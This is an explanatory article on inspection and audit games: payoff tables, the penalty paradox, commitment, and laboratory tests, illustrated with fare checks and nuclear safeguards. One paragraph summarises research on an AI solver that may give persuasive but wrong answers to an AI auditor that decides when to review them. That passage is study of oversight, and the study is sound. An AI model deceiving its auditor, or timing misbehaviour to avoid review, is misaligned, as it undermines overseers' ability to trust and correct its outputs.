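# Inspection and audit games for verifying compliance

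## The basic game between inspector and inspectee

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a conflict between two parties, an inspectee and an inspector. The inspectee must follow a rule but may gain from breaking it. The inspector wants the rule followed but has too few staff, instruments or days to check everything. The rule may be a tax law, a pollution limit, an accounting standard or an arms control treaty. The model comes from game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. People use it to work out how often the inspector should check and how often the inspectee will still break the rule. An inspector who checks records or reports is usually called an auditor.

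In an inspection game, the inspectee can deliberately break a rule and try to hide it. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish these games from quality control, where faults are accidental and nobody hides them. They also exclude search problems, such as a destroyer hunting a submarine, because the submarine breaks no rule by escaping.

### Ticket checks and nuclear material

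In July 1997 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported a complaint by Munich's city treasurer that fines collected by ticket inspectors on the region's public transport covered only about half of what the inspectors cost. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) treats this complaint as a problem in game theory. If the whole network had a single inspector, many passengers would stop paying. The fines would more than cover the inspector's salary, but the transport association would lose those passengers' fares. If there were enough inspectors to check everybody, everybody would pay and there would be no fines to collect. The right number of inspectors lies between these extremes and depends on how passengers respond to it.

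The more serious case is nuclear material. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert plutonium or uranium from civil plants to weapons. Its inspectors cannot be in every plant every day. The agency's stated objective, which Avenhaus and Krieger quote, is timely detection of diversion and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". The stakes are far higher than with an unpaid fare, but the structure is much the same. Checking is partial, the violation is hidden, and punishment follows only if a check and a violation coincide.

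### Players, actions and payoffs

In game theory, a game has players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for that player, and a negative payoff is a loss. The inspector either inspects or does not, and the inspectee either complies or violates. In the simultaneous game, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice, and neither can commit to a policy beforehand.

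The inspectee gets 0 for complying, a gain g for an undetected violation, and −F for a detected one. F is the penalty minus whatever the violator keeps from the violation. The inspector pays c for each inspection, loses L from an undetected violation, and loses a smaller amount a, in addition to c, from a detected one. For now, we assume that an inspection always detects any violation and never produces a false alarm.

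As an example, let g = 1, F = 4, c = 1, L = 10 and a = 2. Each cell of the table gives the inspector's payoff and then the inspectee's, with the example's numbers in brackets.

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | −c, 0 (−1, 0) | −c − a, −F (−3, −4) |
| **Inspector does not inspect** | 0, 0 (0, 0) | −L, g (−10, 1) |

All five quantities are positive, and L is larger than a + c. Without the second condition, inspecting would not be worthwhile even if a violation were certain, and the game would be trivial.

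### Why no pair of certain choices is stable

Suppose the inspector does not inspect and the inspectee complies. The inspectee can then raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by violating. If the inspectee is certain to violate, the inspector does better to inspect, which cuts its loss from 10 to 3. If inspection is certain, the inspectee does better to comply, since 0 is better than −4. But if compliance is certain, the inspector does better to save the cost of the visit by not inspecting, which brings both players back to where they started.

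In every cell of the table, therefore, one of the players would gain by switching to their other choice. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone, so the game has no equilibrium in which both players choose with certainty. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, trace the difficulty to the inspector wanting the inspectee to comply but also wanting to avoid having to inspect.

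The solution is for both players to randomize. Let p be the probability that the inspector inspects and q the probability that the inspectee violates. Each player's expected payoff is the average of its payoffs in the table, weighted by their probabilities. A mixed equilibrium is a pair of randomized strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. A player will mix two actions only if both give the same expected payoff; otherwise it would drop the worse one. So each player's probability must make the other player indifferent between its two actions.

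For the inspectee, compliance gives 0. Violation gives −F with probability p and g with probability 1 − p. Setting the two equal:

(1 − p)g − pF = 0, so p = g/(g + F).

For the inspector, inspecting costs c for certain and a further a if there is a violation. Staying at home costs L if there is a violation. Setting these equal:

c + qa = qL, so q = c/(L − a).

In the example, p = 1/5 = 0.2 and q = 1/8 = 0.125. The inspectee's expected payoff is 0, the same as if it always complied. The inspector's expected payoff is −1.25 whether it inspects (−1 − 0.125 × 2) or not (−0.125 × 10).

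In a thousand rounds, the inspector makes about 200 inspections and finds no violation in 175 of them. The inspectee violates about 125 times, and the inspector catches 25 of those violations and misses 100. The total loss is 1,250, of which 1,000 comes from missed violations, 200 from inspections and 50 from caught violations.

Each player's probability depends only on the other player's stakes, because it must leave the other player indifferent. Raising F therefore does not reduce the violation probability q. Lowering the inspection cost c does, and q falls towards zero as c does, because the inspector has little reason to skip a cheap inspection.

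The value g/(g + F) is also the deterrence threshold, the lowest inspection probability at which the inspectee does at least as well by complying as by violating. If the inspector in the example checked only one time in ten, a violation would earn 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 on average, and the inspectee would violate every time. If the inspector checked more than one time in five, the inspectee would never violate. But an inspector that cannot commit to a policy will not keep the probability above the threshold, because if the inspectee always complied, the inspector would be tempted to save the cost of inspecting. An inspector that announces a policy first and is bound to it can keep the probability above the threshold.

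An indifferent player's own payoffs give it no reason to choose the equilibrium probability over any other. The equilibrium probabilities are the ones at which the opponent cannot gain by switching strategy. Kolokoltsov and colleagues offer another interpretation, in which people don't calculate but members of a large population copy others who seem to be doing better. The violation probability then becomes the share of violators in the population, so q = 0.125 means that one person in eight is currently cheating.

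Fare checks in Munich provide a rough test of the model. A passenger who dodges saves the fare and, if caught, pays the fine instead, so the threshold is the fare divided by the fine. If the fare were 3 euros and the fine 60, the association should check one passenger in twenty. In equilibrium, the average dodger pays as much in fines as the fares would have cost, and the fines cover the cost of the checks. Avenhaus reports that the actual rate of checking in Munich was close to the predicted rate, but the fines covered only half the cost. He suggests that habitual dodgers recognized the inspectors and got away before the check, and that the inspectors took too little account of differences between passengers and hours of the day. If he is right, the checks were less random than the model requires. He also leaves out morals, though many passengers presumably pay because they think they should.

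### Why a caught violation is still a loss

In Avenhaus's model, a transport association receives the fare from an honest passenger and the fine from a fare dodger it catches. If the fine exceeds the fare by more than the cost of a check, the association earns more from a caught dodger than from an honest passenger it doesn't check. Similarly, in Kolokoltsov and colleagues' simplest table, the inspector gets 1 for catching a violator and 0 for leaving a compliant person alone. In the notation used above, a is negative for an inspector that gains more from catching a violator than from compliance.

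That does not work for a treaty. If the IAEA catches a state diverting plutonium, the agency has done its job in one sense, but a state has still tried to build a bomb. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) states the standard assumption that both sides typically prefer legal behaviour to a caught violation, which for the inspector means that the inspection regime has failed. The paper credits this assumption to Michael Maschler, who introduced it in 1966. It is the reason a is positive in the table. A caught violation (−3 for the inspector) is much better than a missed one (−10), but worse than compliance with or without an inspection (−1 or 0). The inspector therefore aims to deter violations. The number of violations caught is a poor measure of success, since an inspector who deterred everybody would catch none.

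The same assumption makes the game non-zero-sum. In a zero-sum game the two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so no outcome can be better than another for both players. Here both players prefer uninspected compliance (0, 0) to a caught violation (−3, −4), so they have a common interest as well as a conflict. That common interest helps explain why a state would accept inspections at all.

Zero-sum models are still useful when the analyst assumes a violation will happen and wants only to detect it as soon as possible, which is how Avenhaus and Krieger use them. The inspectee wants to delay detection, the inspector wants to speed it up, and the best inspection plan depends only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. To study whether the inspectee will violate at all, the analyst needs values for g, F, L and a. Avenhaus and Krieger call such values "political parameters".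 No instrument measures how much an undetected bomb programme is worth to a government, and this seems to me the model's weakest point when applied to a real treaty.

Arms control officials object instead that the modellers always suppose a state might cheat on an agreement it has ratified. Avenhaus replies that this supposition is part of the method. Showing that compliance is an equilibrium requires working out what the state would get by cheating.

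### Becker's offender

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint of a 1968 essay) gives the best-known economic account of deterrence. It models offending as an individual decision rather than a game between inspector and inspectee. A person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. Becker argues that people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, and sees no need for a special theory of criminal motives.

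Society, on the other side, wants to keep its total loss small. This loss includes the harm from offences, minus the offenders' gains, plus the cost of catching, convicting and punishing people. More enforcement reduces offences but costs money, so the best policy generally does not prevent every crime. Becker asks how many offences society should permit. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, describes the answer as an optimal amount of crime, which society reaches by setting the punishment and the probability of conviction.

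The inspectee's calculation is the same in both models. With g = 1 and F = 4, an offender who cares only about the average result stops offending once the chance of being caught passes 0.2. Becker's model treats that chance as fixed from outside, so if the authorities set it at 0.25, the offender complies and it stays at 0.25. In the simultaneous game it would not stay there, because an inspector who expects compliance saves money by not inspecting. Becker's model suits a police force with a settled policy and the budget to carry it out, while the game better describes an inspector who decides each day whether an inspection is worthwhile.

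### From test bans to tax returns

The first serious work on inspection games came out of the Cold War. In the early 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of arms control inspections. Avenhaus and Krieger think the first genuine inspection game in the open literature was probably Melvin Dresher's 1962 zero-sum model, in which an inspector has a few inspections to spread over many periods. Dresher was thinking particularly of how to verify a nuclear test ban.

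Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, divide what followed into three phases. Until about 1968, analysts focused mainly on the test ban and gave little thought to measurement errors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty then turned attention to nuclear accounting, in which an inspector compares the material a plant should hold with what is actually there. Because these measurements are imperfect, analysts had to add statistics to their models. From about 1985, they had to deal with new agreements on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and with what many saw as the failure of nuclear safeguards in Iraq and North Korea.

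By 2002 the models had spread well beyond arms control. In *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) survey work on auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance, and solve a model of data verification in which the inspectee can manipulate the data to conceal a violation. Kolokoltsov and colleagues add tax inspection, supply chains and communication networks to these applications, and note a shift since the early 1990s towards games with many players and non-zero-sum payoffs.

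It is harder to say how much this work has changed what inspectors do. Avenhaus and Krieger, who have spent much of their careers on the subject, write that serious applications of game theory are still rare. For example, they found no real application in the open literature of the many models about customs officers and smugglers' boats, though they suspect that some exist and remain confidential.

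## Whether higher penalties reduce violations

In the simultaneous game, a higher penalty reduces inspection but not violations, a result known as the penalty paradox. The violation probability is c/(L − a), which does not depend on the penalty F. If a legislature raises F from 4 to 9 in the example, the inspection probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1, and the violation probability stays at 0.125.

The adjustment might go as follows. While the inspector still checks one time in five, the average payoff from a violation under the new penalty is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so inspectees stop violating. The inspector then finds nothing and cuts back on visits to reduce its costs. Once it checks less than one time in ten, the average payoff from violating is positive again. Violations return until their rate q reaches one in eight, where q(L − a) = c and an inspection is worth its cost.

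The higher penalty leaves the inspector no better off. In a thousand rounds, the inspector makes 100 inspections instead of 200, which reduces its loss by 100. It catches 12.5 violations on average instead of 25, which reduces the loss by another 25, but it misses 112.5 instead of 100, which adds 125. The total loss is still 1,250.

The argument rests on five premises:

1. Both sides choose at the same time, and the inspector cannot bind itself to an inspection probability.
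2. Each side does what is best for it, given what the other side does.
3. Each side knows the other's payoffs, or learns enough from experience to act as if it did.
4. The penalty affects only the inspectee, so F is absent from the inspector's payoff.
5. Each side has two actions, every inspection costs the same, and the inspector can afford as many inspections as it wants.

Under these premises the inspector's payoffs alone fix the violation probability, and F is not among them.

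### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

The political scientist George Tsebelis gave the paradox its best-known form in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989), which compares deciding whether to go out without an umbrella when it may rain with deciding whether to speed when the police may be nearby. The chance of meeting the police depends on how many people speed, because the police would rather relax when nobody does, whereas the chance of rain does not depend on how many people go out. Tsebelis uses the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a rational opponent like the weather, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone until he found a footprint. His main target is the economic theory of crime that began with Becker, in which the offender faces a fixed chance of being caught.

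Tsebelis's game between drivers and police has the same structure as the inspection game, so a higher fine reduces enforcement and not speeding. In his model, welfare policies that make an honest life more attractive also reduce enforcement and leave crime unchanged. Reducing violations requires changing the enforcer's payoffs.

He applies this to regulated industries, to subordinates in an organization and to economic sanctions between states. Scholars largely agreed that sanctions did not work, yet governments used them more and more. On his account, if a sanction would cost the target country more than it gains from the offence, the game has only a mixed equilibrium and making the sanction harsher changes nothing. If the sanction would cost less than that gain, the target offends every time. In organizations, he expects superiors to raise rewards and penalties to save on monitoring. That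 reasoning leaves out the extra undetected violations, which in the example cancel the whole saving.

Tsebelis admits that his empirical evidence is indirect. He cites a 1978 review by Daniel Nagin for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found the evidence too weak to confirm that penalties deter crime. But studies might also find no effect because offenders don't know the penalties, or because legislatures raise penalties when crime is rising. Some later field studies found an effect and others found none. To support the paradox, a study would have to show that inspections fell when penalties rose.

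He also argues that the result holds even if the players do not know each other's payoffs exactly. Suppose police officers and drivers differ a little among themselves, so each player is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs. Each driver may then make a definite choice, but the share who speed approaches the equilibrium probability as the differences shrink.

His claim about sequential play is less convincing. He writes that if the police choose a rate above the deterrence threshold, the public will stop violating and the police will then want to reduce the rate. This assumes that the police can reduce it, but an inspector bound to its announced rate cannot. With a higher penalty, such an inspector can secure compliance with fewer inspections.

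### Who receives the fine and who pays the bonus

The paradox no longer holds if the penalty affects the inspector's payoff. In the two-player game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues start from, the inspector keeps the fine. If an inspection always detects a violation, the equilibrium violation rate is the inspection cost divided by the sum of the criminal profit and the fine, so a higher fine reduces violations. In the running example, if the inspector receives the extra 5 when F rises from 4 to 9, its loss from a caught violation, a, falls from 2 to −3, and the violation rate q falls from 1/8 to 1/13.

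The effect reverses if harsher punishment costs the inspector more, as it might if longer prison sentences came out of the inspector's own budget. If the harsher penalty raised a from 2 to 4, q would rise to 1/6, because the inspector would gain less from catching a violator and it would take more violations to make inspecting worthwhile.

Rewards follow the same logic. Giving the inspector a bonus of 2 for each caught violation lowers a to 0 and q to 1/10 in the simultaneous game. Tsebelis's conclusion about rewards for honest people holds only if someone other than the inspector pays the rewards. If the inspector pays 1 to every compliant inspectee it visits, visits cost it more and q rises to 2/9.

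Rewarding inspectors can also increase violations. Luciano Andreozzi, whose work Kolokoltsov and colleagues cite, found this in some versions of the game where the inspector moves first. It could happen in the example if the inspector can commit itself to a rate of checking. Normally it would check slightly more than one time in five, so that nobody violates. But if it earned a bonus of more than 42 for each catch, it would do better to check slightly less than one time in five, so that everybody violated and it could collect the bonuses. The bonus has to be this large because the inspector also bears the loss from missed violations. A much smaller bonus would have the same effect on an inspector who bore little of that loss.

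Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, reach a related result for an agent hired to monitor misbehaviour that others cannot observe, such as doping. In their model, a higher punishment can weaken deterrence because it lowers the maximum amount of monitoring the agent can be induced to do. If the agent cares strongly about curbing the offence, larger payments for detections lead to less monitoring and more misbehaviour.

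### More than two choices

In *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?* (1992), Hirshleifer and Rasmusen questioned whether the paradox extends beyond games in which each side has two actions. Tsebelis had already considered criminals who can choose among several crimes. His general result is that changing one player's payoffs either leaves that player's mixture unchanged or changes which actions are in it. In the second case, higher penalties may reduce violations considerably.

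Suppose the inspectee in the example can also commit a small violation, which gains 0.3 if undetected and loses 1.7 if caught. The inspector loses 6 if a small violation goes undetected and 1 plus the cost of the inspection if it is caught. The inspectee does better by complying than by committing the small violation when the inspection probability exceeds 0.3/(0.3 + 1.7) = 0.15. At first the inspector checks one time in five to deter the large violation, which is often enough to make the small one worse than complying. The inspectee therefore commits the large violation one time in eight and otherwise complies.

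If the penalty for the large violation rises from 4 to 9, the inspector needs to check only 10% of the time to deter it, but 15% of the time to deter the small one. In the new equilibrium, the inspector checks 15% of the time, and the inspectee commits the small violation 20% of the time and otherwise complies. The higher penalty eliminates large violations, but the total number of violations rises because the small ones that replace them are more frequent. The inspector's expected loss falls only slightly, from 1.25 to 1.2.

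The effect of a higher penalty depends just as much on the inspector's choices. If the inspector visits the easiest sites first, each further inspection costs more. Suppose one more inspection costs 5p, which equals the original cost of 1 when p is 0.2. The inspector then has no reason to change its inspection rate when q(L − a) = 5p. At F = 4, this gives q = 0.125, as before. At F = 9, the deterrence threshold is 0.1, so one more inspection costs 0.5 and q falls to 0.0625. The higher penalty now halves both inspections and violations, because the remaining inspections are cheaper and fewer violations are enough to justify them.

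*Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015) models one inspector who faces a large population and keeps the fines. Each additional unit of the inspector's resources raises the chance of detection by less than the one before. For any given average level of crime, the inspector spends more when the fine is higher, whereas the penalty paradox depends on the opposite reaction.

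An inspector may also lack the capacity to reach the threshold. Suppose it has the staff to check only 15% of the time. With F = 4, a violation earns 0.85 − 0.6 = 0.25 on average, so the inspectee always violates and the inspector always uses its full capacity. Raising F to 9 lowers the threshold to 0.1, which the inspector can reach, and violations fall from every round to one round in eight. Raising F beyond that does not reduce violations further. This seems the most important exception in practice, since it covers any agency that would inspect more if it had the staff.

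### Repeated play and large populations

Most inspectors meet the same inspectees again. In Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis (1990), *Crime and Punishment: Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?*, William Bianco objected that Tsebelis should have modelled a repeated game. Repetition alone is not enough to remove the paradox. If both players know which round is last, they play the one-shot equilibrium in that round. Nothing they do in the previous round can change that, so they play the one-shot equilibrium there too, and so on back to the first round.

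If there is no known last round, the inspector can have a reason to keep its inspection rate up. Suppose inspectees can observe the rate and comply as long as it stays at 0.2, but return to the one-shot equilibrium for good if it drops. The inspector loses 0.2 per round by keeping the rate up. If it drops the rate, it saves 0.2 once but then loses 1.25 instead of 0.2 in every later round. It therefore keeps the rate up if it values the next round at 16% or more of the present one. Raising the penalty to F = 9 lowers the required inspection rate to 0.1 and this threshold to 8%, so a higher penalty can make full compliance possible for a less patient inspector. The argument's weak point is its assumption that inspectees can observe the rate, since each inspectee sees only a few visits.

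The title of the 1990 exchange also raises the question of whether two players are enough. Adding inspectees who gain different amounts from violating does not by itself change the result. If inspectees look the same to the inspector and every inspection costs the same, the inspector is still willing to randomize only when one in eight is violating. Those who gain the most will be the violators, but the penalty does not affect the share of inspectees who violate.

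Instead of calculating, people may copy others who do better, as in the evolutionary model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues. Tsebelis argues that this kind of short-sighted adjustment leads to the same equilibrium. That is right about long-run averages, but in simple versions the violation and inspection rates keep circling the equilibrium without settling there. After the penalty rises, violations fall until inspectors notice and inspect less, and then violations rise again. Observers who stopped measuring during the fall would conclude that the higher penalty had worked.

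Kolokoltsov and colleagues also consider an inspector that takes into account how its choices affect later crime. Such an inspector has reason to keep checking when violations are rare, whereas the paradox is based on the assumption that it will stop.

The same instability occurs when the players are machine learning systems. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models a game between two AI systems. A solver answers questions and may give a persuasive but wrong answer, and an auditor decides whether to send the answer for a resource-intensive review. In the equilibrium of the basic game, a harsher penalty for the solver lowers the audit rate but does not change the rate of misbehaviour. The paper shows that the two systems will not generally settle at this equilibrium during training, and it proposes a controller that keeps adjusting the rewards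 of both. In tests with the small language model Qwen2.5-7B, the controller reduced false answers on programming benchmarks by as much as 52%. This result does not contradict the paradox, because the controller changes the auditor's rewards as well as the solver's.

### Tests in the laboratory

Researchers can rarely observe inspections, violations and penalties together in the field. The most direct test is a laboratory experiment with 196 people in Leipzig, reported in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009). The participants first earned money in a quiz. Half then became inspectees, who could steal from each other, and half became inspectors. In each period the computer formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors and assigned each inspector to one inspectee.

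A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector gave up 5 points to inspect and earned 10 if the inspection caught a thief. A caught thief lost 6 points under the low penalty and 25 under the high one, but kept the 5 points from the theft. Each person played 15 periods with each penalty, for a total of 5,880 decisions. One experiment started with the low penalty and the other with the high one, so that the order would not distort the comparison.

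In equilibrium, people should steal half the time under both penalties, because an inspection costs half the inspector's reward. Inspectors should check 5/6 of the time under the low penalty and 5/25 of the time under the high one. The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the period averages. The first range is for the experiment that began with the low penalty, and the second is for the other experiment.

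| | Theft predicted | Theft observed | Inspection predicted | Inspection observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low penalty** | 50% | 54–66%, 64–72% | 83% | 48–56%, 54–64% |
| **High penalty** | 50% | 33–46%, 44–52% | 20% | 31–40%, 42–56% |

Inspectors checked less when the penalty was high, as the paradox predicts, but cut back far less than they should have. Theft also fell, which the paradox rules out. In Rauhut and Junker's statistical model, the high penalty reduced an inspectee's odds of stealing by about two-thirds.

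Much of the fall in theft occurred because the inspectors reduced their checks too little to offset the higher penalty. Under the low penalty, they checked about 55% of the time, well below the 83% threshold, so a theft earned about 1.7 points on average. Under the high penalty, they checked about 42% of the time, well above the 20% threshold, so a theft lost about 5.5 points on average. Many people still stole despite the expected loss.

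Rauhut and Junker therefore conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully rational. They simulated players who learn from experience but decide partly at random. Without randomness, the theft and inspection rates swung widely but averaged close to the equilibrium. When chance had about half the weight in decisions, the rates resembled those in the laboratory. The simulation describes the data more than it tests the explanation, because they chose the amount of randomness to fit the data and acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of randomness. The payoffs are also a problem, because the predicted theft rate of 50% is what people would produce by tossing coins.

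Quantal response equilibrium offers a similar explanation. People choose the better action more often but not always, and they make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Each side also expects the other to make such mistakes. In a common version, the probability of choosing an action is 1/(1 + e^(−λd)), where d is its advantage over the alternative and λ measures how strongly people respond to that advantage. If λ is 1 in the running example, raising F from 4 to 9 lowers the inspection probability from about 0.55 to 0.37 and the violation probability from about 0.15 to 0.06. Both also fell in Leipzig. The inspectee's own penalty now affects the violation probability because a higher penalty makes violating a worse mistake.

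*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) reports the same two effects, less inspection and less theft. Its experiment had the same design and number of people, and the sessions were probably the same, so the two papers should count as one test. Rauhut suggests another explanation, slow learning. He compared behaviour with fictitious play, a model in which each player responds to the average of the opponent's past choices, and found that people learned slowly. The deterrent effect should fade once inspectors have adjusted if slow learning is the whole explanation, but it should last if people keep making random errors. Fifteen periods at each penalty level are too few to tell which is right.

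*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) later tested the theory's other prediction, that a larger reward for inspectors reduces crime and leaves the inspection rate unchanged. In the experiment, 200 people played a similar game of theft and inspection. Stronger incentives for inspectors reduced crime but also increased inspection. The theory predicts that, in equilibrium, people respond only to their opponent's incentives, but in both experiments they also responded to their own.

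In laboratory experiments, harsher penalties do not always deter violations, even when enforcement does not weaken in response. Hörisch and Strassmair (2008), in *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis*, varied the severity and probability of punishment for stealing from another participant. In comparisons between participants, stronger deterrent incentives were associated with more stealing except at very high levels, although selfish participants behaved as deterrence theory predicts. Baumann and Friehe (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, let participants decide whether to punish on uncertain evidence. The size of the sanction affected neither how often they punished nor how potential violators behaved, though potential violators responded strongly to the expected probability of punishment. The violation rates alone in these experiments could be mistaken for evidence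 of the paradox.

A more recent experiment challenges the prediction that higher penalties reduce inspection. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) had 675 people play an online game once, in groups of three. A potential offender could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. A monitor chose a detection probability between 25% and 85%, at a cost that rose with the probability. Depending on the group, the monitor, another participant or a random computer draw set the sanction for a detected taker at between 100 and 1,900 points. The offender saw the sanction but not the detection probability.

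Monitors chose higher detection probabilities at higher sanctions when a person had chosen the sanction, but not when the computer had drawn it. The monitors earned nothing for catching a taker and lost nothing if one escaped, so a monitor who cared only about money would always have chosen the lowest probability. Their behaviour probably reflects a wish to protect the donation or to punish, and it is weak evidence of how inspectors behave when they weigh the cost of each visit against what they might find. It does suggest that a person who sets a severe penalty can convey a determination that inspectors come to share.

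Higher sanctions also reduced taking. Among offenders who expected a low chance of detection, in groups where another participant set the sanction, the estimates imply that about 74% would take the money at a sanction of 100 points and 32% at 1,300. Friehe and colleagues paid offenders for correctly guessing the detection probability at each sanction level, and the average guess hardly changed with the sanction. About 34% of offenders expected more monitoring when the sanction was higher, and only the 33% who expected less anticipated the reaction that the paradox requires. An offender who does not expect monitors to monitor less has good reason to be deterred by a higher penalty.

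## Committing to a random inspection policy in advance

Under inspector leadership, the inspector chooses an inspection probability p and commits to it before the inspectee acts. The inspectee then decides whether to violate, knowing p but not whether an inspection will take place on a particular day. Avenhaus and colleagues describe a leader as an inspector that both announces its strategy and commits to it. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied competition between two firms in which one sets its output before the other.

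An inspector that announces it will check one time in five, but remains free to break that promise, is still playing the simultaneous game. Leadership also differs from a reputation for vigilance. An inspector that relies on its reputation can stop checking at any time, and continues only because it expects more violations if it stops.

An inspector can commit to a fixed schedule, but the inspectee then knows the inspection dates. If the inspector visits every fifth day, the inspectee complies on that day and violates on the other four. With the payoffs of the running example (g = 1, F = 4, c = 1, L = 10, a = 2), the inspector loses 41 every five days, or 8.2 a day. An inspector that uses a random draw to visit with probability 0.2 each day makes as many visits on average and loses far less, provided it can commit to following the draw.

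### What the inspector gains

If the inspector commits to inspecting with a probability p below 0.2, the inspectee violates every time. The inspector then loses 3 when it inspects and 10 when it does not, for an average loss of 10 − 7p, which falls toward 8.6 as p approaches 0.2. At p = 0.2 the inspectee can do no better than comply, and the inspector's loss drops to 0.2, the average cost of its inspections. Any higher probability only adds to that cost.

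In the simultaneous game the inspector also checks one time in five, but its expected loss is 1.25. Von Stengel shows that the difference comes from the inspectee's violations. The inspectee complies seven times in eight, when the inspector's average loss is 0.2, and violates one time in eight, when the average loss is 8.6. Commitment removes the violations without changing how often the inspector checks. The inspectee's expected payoff is 0 in both games, so it is no worse off when the inspector commits.

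The penalty now affects the result because it determines how much inspection the leader needs. The table shows the inspection probability, the violation probability and the inspector's expected loss.

| | F = 4 | F = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Simultaneous game** | p = 0.2, q = 0.125, loss 1.25 | p = 0.1, q = 0.125, loss 1.25 |
| **Inspector leadership** | p = 0.2, q = 0, loss 0.2 | p = 0.1, q = 0, loss 0.1 |

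The leader pays cg/(g + F) for full compliance, so a penalty of 99 would reduce the inspection probability to one in a hundred. The same effect arises in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026), which models a decision maker, such as a lender, that scores applicants and audits some of their claims. The model has to cap the penalty, since otherwise the lender could keep raising it, audit almost nobody and deter just as much lying. In practice, the cap comes from statute or from what the violator can pay.

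### Maschler's argument

The idea of committing to an inspection policy in advance goes back to Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*. Either player might like to move first, but Maschler argued that only the inspector can. The inspector can announce random checks without contradicting any promise, whereas the inspectee cannot openly threaten to break the rule because it has already promised to obey it.

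At exactly p = 0.2, the inspectee is indifferent between complying and violating. Maschler assumed that it then chooses the action that is better for the inspector. The result barely changes without this assumption. If the inspector commits to 0.21 instead, a violation earns the inspectee 0.79 − 0.84 = −0.05 on average, so it strictly prefers to comply, and the inspector's payoff falls by only 0.01 per round.

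Later authors derived Maschler's assumption from the structure of the game. Suppose the inspectee sometimes violated at an inspection probability of 0.2, where it is indifferent. The inspector would then want a probability slightly above 0.2, but whichever one it picked, a slightly smaller one would secure compliance with less inspection. The inspector would have no best policy, so the game would have no equilibrium. The only equilibrium is therefore the one in which the inspectee complies at the threshold. A real inspector would want a margin above the threshold anyway, because it can only estimate g and F.

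Leadership also fits inspectors' experience better than the simultaneous game, which always predicts some violations. In *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter of their 1996 book *Compliance Quantified*, Avenhaus and Canty observe that inspectees behave legally in the vast majority of cases. This is only weak support for leadership, though, since many inspectees would comply without any inspection and nobody counts the violations that inspectors miss.

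Leshem and Tabbach (2012), in *Commitment versus Flexibility in Enforcement Games*, dispute the claim that only the inspector can lead. They argue that an offender can also lead, without announcing a violation, by committing one that everybody sees. A company that spills oil, for example, cannot undo the spill, and the authority then decides how hard to investigate. In their model, catching the offender also repairs part of the harm, so the authority has a reason to investigate without prior commitment. The offender keeps the spill small to avoid provoking a thorough investigation.

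In that setting the authority sometimes does better by waiting. If penalties are low, commitment deters little, and the authority gains more by matching its effort to the size of the offence. Commitment is more valuable if stepping up an investigation costs little. Leshem and Tabbach allow the authority to commit only to a uniform level of investigation, and a commitment that varied with the size of the offence would do better. Their argument also concerns violations that are visible from the start. In an inspection game the violation is hidden, so the authority has nothing to respond to until it inspects.

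### When the inspector does not know the gain

The inspector in the example knows that a violation is worth 1 to the inspectee. In *Inspector Leadership with Incomplete Information* (1991), Avenhaus, Okada and Zamir studied the harder case in which the inspector doesn't know this value. For example, if most inspectees gain 1 from an undetected violation but a few gain 4, then with F = 4 the threshold is 0.2 for most of them and 0.5 for the few.

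An inspector that cannot tell high-gain inspectees from the others has to inspect everyone with the same probability. At 0.5, everybody complies and the inspector loses 0.5. At 0.2, only the high-gain inspectees violate, and the inspector loses an average of 8.4 to each of them in addition to the 0.2 for inspections. If they make up 10% of the population, the total loss is 0.2 + 0.84 = 1.04, so the inspector should commit to 0.5. If they make up 2%, the total is about 0.37, so the inspector does better to commit to 0.2 and tolerate their violations. The losses are equal when the share is about 3.6%.

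The inspector therefore no longer always aims for full compliance. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove a similar result for applicants who differ in how much they lose when caught. The best uniform audit rate deters some of them but not the rest, so remaining fraud does not mean the audit has failed. But in the example an undetected violation costs only ten times as much as an inspection. If it cost thousands of times as much, the inspector would commit to the higher rate even if the high-gain inspectees were very rare.

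### The temptation to stop inspecting

The main objection to leadership is that full compliance gives the inspector an incentive to stop inspecting, as it does in the simultaneous game. An inspector that secretly skipped its visits would save 0.2 per round for as long as the inspectees believed the announcement. Inspectees who understand this will not believe the announcement, and both sides will then be playing the simultaneous game again.

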